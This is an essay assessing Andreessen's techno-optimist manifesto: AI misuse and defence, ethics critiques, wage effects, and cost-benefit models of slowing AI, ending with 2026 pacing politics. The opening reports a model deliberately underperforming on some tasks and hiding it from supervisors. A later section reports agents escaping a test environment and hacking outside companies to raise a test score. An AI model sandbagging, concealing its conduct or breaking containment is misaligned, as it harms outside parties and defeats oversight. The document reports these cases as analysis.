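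This behaviour is goal-like in the sense that matters. The tasks were matched for difficulty, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap in performance, and nobody had asked the model to do worse. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no goals, unless a goal has to be conscious.

The drop doesn't show a wish to harm anyone. It came with signs of ethical doubt, and some of the tasks looked dubious, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. But the model hid what it was doing, and supervisors can't correct behaviour they don't notice. In Andreessen's favour, people did eventually find both problems and kept one of the models off the market.

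### Misuse and defence

Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He answers that what they would do with it is already a crime, and that nobody can lock AI away like plutonium. So he proposes using AI for defence, to protect computers, prepare for biological attacks, hunt terrorists, and attach cryptographic signatures to genuine videos so that people can spot fakes. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a company can use a model to find holes in its software before attackers do.

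But AI is giving attackers a great deal of help. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows what the models can do against a well-built but unattended network. It doesn't show how they would fare against defenders with equally good AI.

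Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. Which effect is larger depends partly on bottlenecks. In computer security, an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to fix every important hole, including those in hospitals and town councils with old software and few technical staff. Defense is probably even harder in biology. AI might speed up the design of a pathogen and a vaccine equally, but the vaccine still has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution.

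Defenders would do best if they got the strongest models first and had time to use them. Andreessen also wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which would make that harder because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. His two proposals conflict unless open models stay well behind the best closed ones, in which case defenders keep some of their lead.

The institute's result also partly answers his question about the danger zone. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the institute says its test supports that rating.

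### Which problems, and who chooses them?

AI-risk critics mostly share Andreessen's belief in the power of intelligence but fear where it leads. Many AI-ethics critics disagree with him at a more basic level, because they distrust the idea of a general intelligence that people could build and scale up.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the idea that intelligence drives all progress to eugenics in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they see behind the race to build artificial general intelligence. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Eugenicists ranked people by supposed mental worth and hoped to perfect society by breeding from those they ranked highest. Gebru and Torres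 see a similar hope in plans to reach utopia by building a superior mind. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so developers should build tools with defined uses.

The history of eugenics is real, and it bears on the evidence for Andreessen's claim, since a eugenics advocate helped compile the national IQ scores. But an idea with bad origins can still be useful. The correlation coefficient works, even though Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed it, were both eugenicists. Andreessen also writes that technology doesn't care about anyone's race, and he hopes for a population of 50 billion, whereas eugenicists wanted to limit who could have children. The engineering objection is harder for him to dismiss because it doesn't depend on this history.

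In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is mainly a marketing term for various kinds of automation, and that promises of salvation and warnings of extinction both make the product seem more powerful than it is. They underestimate what the technology can do, as models have now proved a conjecture left open since 1991. But they also want people to ask what a system automates, who benefits and who is harmed, and those questions matter more if the systems work.

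Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, focuses mostly on who profits. Marx regards techno-optimism as a creed that lets technology investors present their own interests as humanity's. In the 2024 series *Data Vampires*, Marx looked at the electricity and water that data centres take from surrounding areas.

Many of these critics also reject the AI-risk critics' picture of superintelligence, which they think distracts from present harm and flatters the companies. The two groups can't both be right about how capable AI may become, but a person can still worry both that powerful AI will escape control and that its owners will have too much power in the meantime.

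Someone also has to choose which problems a "universal problem solver" works on. "Give us a real world problem," Andreessen writes, and technology will solve it. In a market, buyers mostly choose the problems, and those with more money have more say. The drug eflornithine cures a form of sleeping sickness, a deadly disease of poor people in rural Africa. Its maker stopped producing it for that purpose in the 1990s because it wasn't profitable. A few years later the same compound was on sale in the United States as a cream to reduce women's facial hair. Production for sleeping sickness resumed only after campaigners and the World Health Organization pressed for it. The science was already done, so more intelligence wouldn't have helped those patients much. Markets do create the wealth that pays for public research and welfare programmes, as Andreessen would point out, but somebody still has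 to decide to spend it that way.

### Does everyone share the gains?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that societies choose the direction of technology, and that better machines don't automatically make workers better off. Andreessen thinks better machines do, because employers pay workers according to what they produce. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that wages depend on how much one more worker would add to output, which can stay flat while output per worker rises. They illustrate this with an old joke about a factory that employs only a man, to feed the dog, and a dog, to keep the man away from the machines. Output per worker is very high, but the owner has no reason to hire a second man because he would add nothing.

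Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical case is early industrial Britain. In *Engels' Pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages later grew strongly, which Andreessen counts as proof that technology raises pay. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute that growth partly to new kinds of work, trade unions and wider voting rights. For AI, they want governments to use taxes and research funding to favour tools that make workers more useful over tools that merely replace them.

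Andreessen, following Hayek, doubts that governments know enough to steer technology well. He also argues that people outside the industry already get nearly all the benefit, since innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. He therefore calls innovation "inherently philanthropic". The figure comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), in which the economist William Nordhaus examined productivity, prices and profits from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations as profit beyond a normal return on capital. Most of the rest went to buyers as competition lowered prices.

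That is good evidence against the idea that innovators usually keep most of the gains. But it is an average across the whole economy, including many improvements that rivals soon copied, and a company that dominated AI might keep far more. It also compares group totals rather than what each person receives. If 1,000 shareholders split 2% of the value and 100 million customers split 98%, each shareholder gets about 2,000 times as much as each customer.

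Nordhaus's estimate leaves out what happens to workers whom a new machine displaces. The power loom made cloth much cheaper, and buyers gained enormously, as his estimate would suggest. Britain's handloom weavers also benefited from cheaper cloth, but their wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

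## Does slowing AI cost lives?

Andreessen thinks harms like these are no reason to wait, because he believes any slowdown of AI will cause deaths too. In the manifesto, he names car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

This argument assumes both that delaying AI causes deaths and that failing to prevent a death is morally the same as killing somebody. The first assumption is reasonable for medicine. If AI eventually helps to find a cure, delaying AI by a year will usually delay the cure by a year, and people the cure would have saved will die in that time. Long clinical trials put these deaths further in the future but don't prevent them.

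Andreessen's claim that any slowdown in AI will cost lives is too strong. A slowdown, meaning a deliberate delay in developing or releasing more capable AI, costs lives only if the delayed systems would have saved some. The day after the manifesto came out, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives AI could end. 404 Media accused Andreessen of arguing against a strawman. Most people who want a slowdown want to slow the most powerful general-purpose models, not software that reads X-rays. But scientists use general-purpose models too, so holding those back could delay some cures.

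### Is delay a form of murder?

Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot imagined people racing to save five others from drowning. They may drive past one person who needs help, letting that person die, but they may not run over someone stuck on the road to reach the five, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

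James Rachels rejected the moral distinction between killing and letting die in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). He described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same, finds the boy drowning, and watches him die. The man who watches seems just as bad. But both men want the child dead, whereas an official who asks for safety tests before a company releases a model doesn't want anyone to die. So even Rachels's example doesn't show that the official is a murderer.

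Andreessen has a better case against outright bans. A government that bans a life-saving technology is doing something like snatching a rope from a rescuer, which is more than letting a swimmer drown. But drug regulators routinely keep promising drugs off the market until companies have finished their trials, and some patients die waiting. Doctors running a trial may also give half the patients a placebo, even though the drug might have saved them. Calling every preventable death a form of murder would make these regulators and doctors murderers.

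Few people would accept that delaying a drug to test it is murder, because testing also saves lives. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Andreessen could fairly say that regulators are often too slow, but he would still have to show that a particular delay causes more deaths than it prevents, and calling the delay murder is not evidence of that.

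Investors would also be to blame under his rule, since the money a venture capital firm puts into video games could have bought malaria nets. Haste would be as blameworthy as delay, because a company that releases a dangerous model too early has also failed to prevent deaths.

### How long a delay would be worth it?

Suppose that 60 million people die each year, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a one-year slowdown delays the whole benefit by a year. The slowdown would then result in 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented.

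Now suppose that the same slowdown lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives in expectation, meaning on average across all the ways things could go. (In most of them it saves nobody.) Dividing 80 million by 6 million gives about 13, so a delay of up to 13 years would be worth it. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

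| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Fall in extinction risk | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 1 percentage point | about 13 years |
| 100% | 60 million | 1 percentage point | about 1.3 years |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.1 percentage points | about 7 weeks |
| 10% or 100% | 6 or 60 million | none | none |

Andreessen is in the bottom row. He thinks the extinction risk is imaginary, so a slowdown can't reduce it and every day of delay does harm with no benefit. Critics who worry about AI risk think a slowdown would reduce it considerably. Their disagreement depends more on the size of that reduction, which nobody can measure, than on how many lives AI could save.

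The table counts every life equally. Counting years of life instead would favour longer delays, because most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would take decades from the average person. That changes if AI could reverse ageing, because each person it saved might then gain centuries.

### Bostrom and Jones on the same trade-off

Bostrom (2003) made a far more extreme version of this calculation in *Astronomical Waste*, because he included people who don't exist yet. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold so many people that each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that cutting existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His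 reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause lasts years or decades.

This depends on giving possible future people as much weight as living ones. Someone who cares only about people alive today also has to worry that they will die before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. People should therefore prefer launching to never launching at any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

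Waiting for safer AI may be better than either choice. If the risk is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of about eight months. Waiting a full year would remove about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die each year in the model, and four in five of them would have survived to benefit from an immediate launch, so about 2% of people would lose that benefit during the wait. The best wait is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

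The 2.5% is too high, though. Bostrom gets it by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. By his own count, 170,000 people die each day, which works out to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using that rate in his formula raises the best wait in the 20% example from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but still much longer than Bostrom's.

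Bostrom suggests, without recommending a policy, moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers would learn most about safety by studying the real system. He also points out that old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, isn't persuaded. He calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65.

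In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones supposes that each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures as illustrations.

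How long people should keep using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, Jones finds that they should use AI for 40 years. They would face a one-in-three chance of extinction but, if they survived, would be 55 times richer. If wellbeing has an upper limit, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a 4% total risk of extinction.

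In a second model, people take a single gamble on AI at the start. If wellbeing has an upper limit, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only about 7% even for infinite wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because people who are already comfortable gain a lot from longer lives and little from more money. Andreessen is therefore right to put lives at the centre of his argument, but this makes it depend heavily on how much medical progress AI brings.

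Jones leaves out the option of making AI safer first. He considers it later in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight given to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Andreessen's objection wouldn't apply to spending that reduced the risk without slowing AI.

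### Would a slowdown make anyone safer?

Andreessen has three further arguments, about incumbents, enforcement and China. If he is right, a slowdown would improve safety less than these calculations assume, or even make things worse.

In the June essay, Andreessen (2023) warns that the "Bootleggers" usually win. He argues that large AI companies would welcome rules that turned them into a government-approved cartel, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He compares this with American banking after the 2008 crisis, when reforms meant to restrain the biggest banks left them bigger. The danger is real because a big company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over far more revenue. Lawmakers can reduce it by applying rules only to developers of the most powerful models. A mandatory wait is also poorly suited to protecting the market leader, which has the most to lose from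 a delay, unless its competitors have to wait too.

His second argument is that anyone can learn to build AI from free online courses, so stopping people would take a world government that watched every computer, and he thinks a free society wouldn't survive that. This is a good argument against a total ban, but a weaker one against rules for the few companies that can afford to train the most advanced models, because training them requires enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Bostrom shares some of the worry, though, and warns that a long pause could create a powerful apparatus of control, or last until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could enforce the pause.

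Andreessen regards China as the greatest risk. He believes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling people and intends to spread that vision around the world. An American slowdown would help China take the lead. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, especially for long. If the work moved to a less careful developer, the slowdown would cause deaths through delay and also raise the risk of catastrophe. But a runaway AI system would threaten China too, so its government has its own reasons to agree to limits. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the data centres were idle.

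In the June essay, Andreessen proposes letting big companies build AI as fast as they can, but without government protection from competition. He wants startups and open-source developers to be free to compete with them, governments to work with industry on defence, and the West to use AI to stay ahead of China.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a middle position in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to the manifesto. Buterin agrees that technology is usually good for people but thinks AI might be an exception, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people and slow down the risky ones. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for "defensive", among other things. He also complains that too many plans from both accelerationists and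 their opponents give a small group "extreme and opaque power", Unchained reported.

Andreessen also likes defensive technology, but he won't slow other technology down so that it can be developed first. Buterin's approach avoids much of the loss of life in the "murder" argument, because work on vaccines could go ahead at full speed while riskier work waited. But the two can be hard to separate, because the same general-purpose model may help with both. A government might therefore have to restrict certain uses of a model when it can't sensibly restrict the model itself.

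### Pacing and politics in 2026

By 2026 many people who build AI wanted at least the ability to slow down. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

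A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) later put the number of signers at 1,324. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex). They did not ask for an immediate pause, so Andreessen can't fairly accuse them of delaying any cures yet. OpenAI itself backed the effort in a statement that thezvi reproduced.

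Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, but opposed a general pause. If AI could prevent a tenth of deaths, delaying all its medical benefits by 90 days would lead to about 1.5 million deaths. To be worth it, the wait would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 5,400. If AI could prevent every death, the required cut would be about 1 in 540. Scientists could presumably use the new model during the wait, so lives would be lost only because its successors arrived later. But four 90-day waits would add up to a delay of about a year.

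David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is Andreessen's Bootlegger argument. Anthropic could afford to comply with rules that would strain a smaller company. But Anthropic would also have to wait, and some backers of its largest competitors have been paying to oppose AI regulation.

Much of that money goes through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections). Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that it started in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, it aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. People who work for or invest in OpenAI supplied much of the funding. OpenAI has backed the pacing statement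 while people close to it have paid to defeat supporters of regulation, so it is hard to place them all on one side of Andreessen's story about Baptists and Bootleggers.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives figures from the Intercept's analysis of campaign records. Leading the Future and its main opponent, Public First, together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June, but told the Intercept that the spending had helped draw attention to AI. Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general election races by 26 October.

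Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was the groups' biggest general election bet. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. This may overstate AI's role, since the president's party usually does badly in midterm elections.
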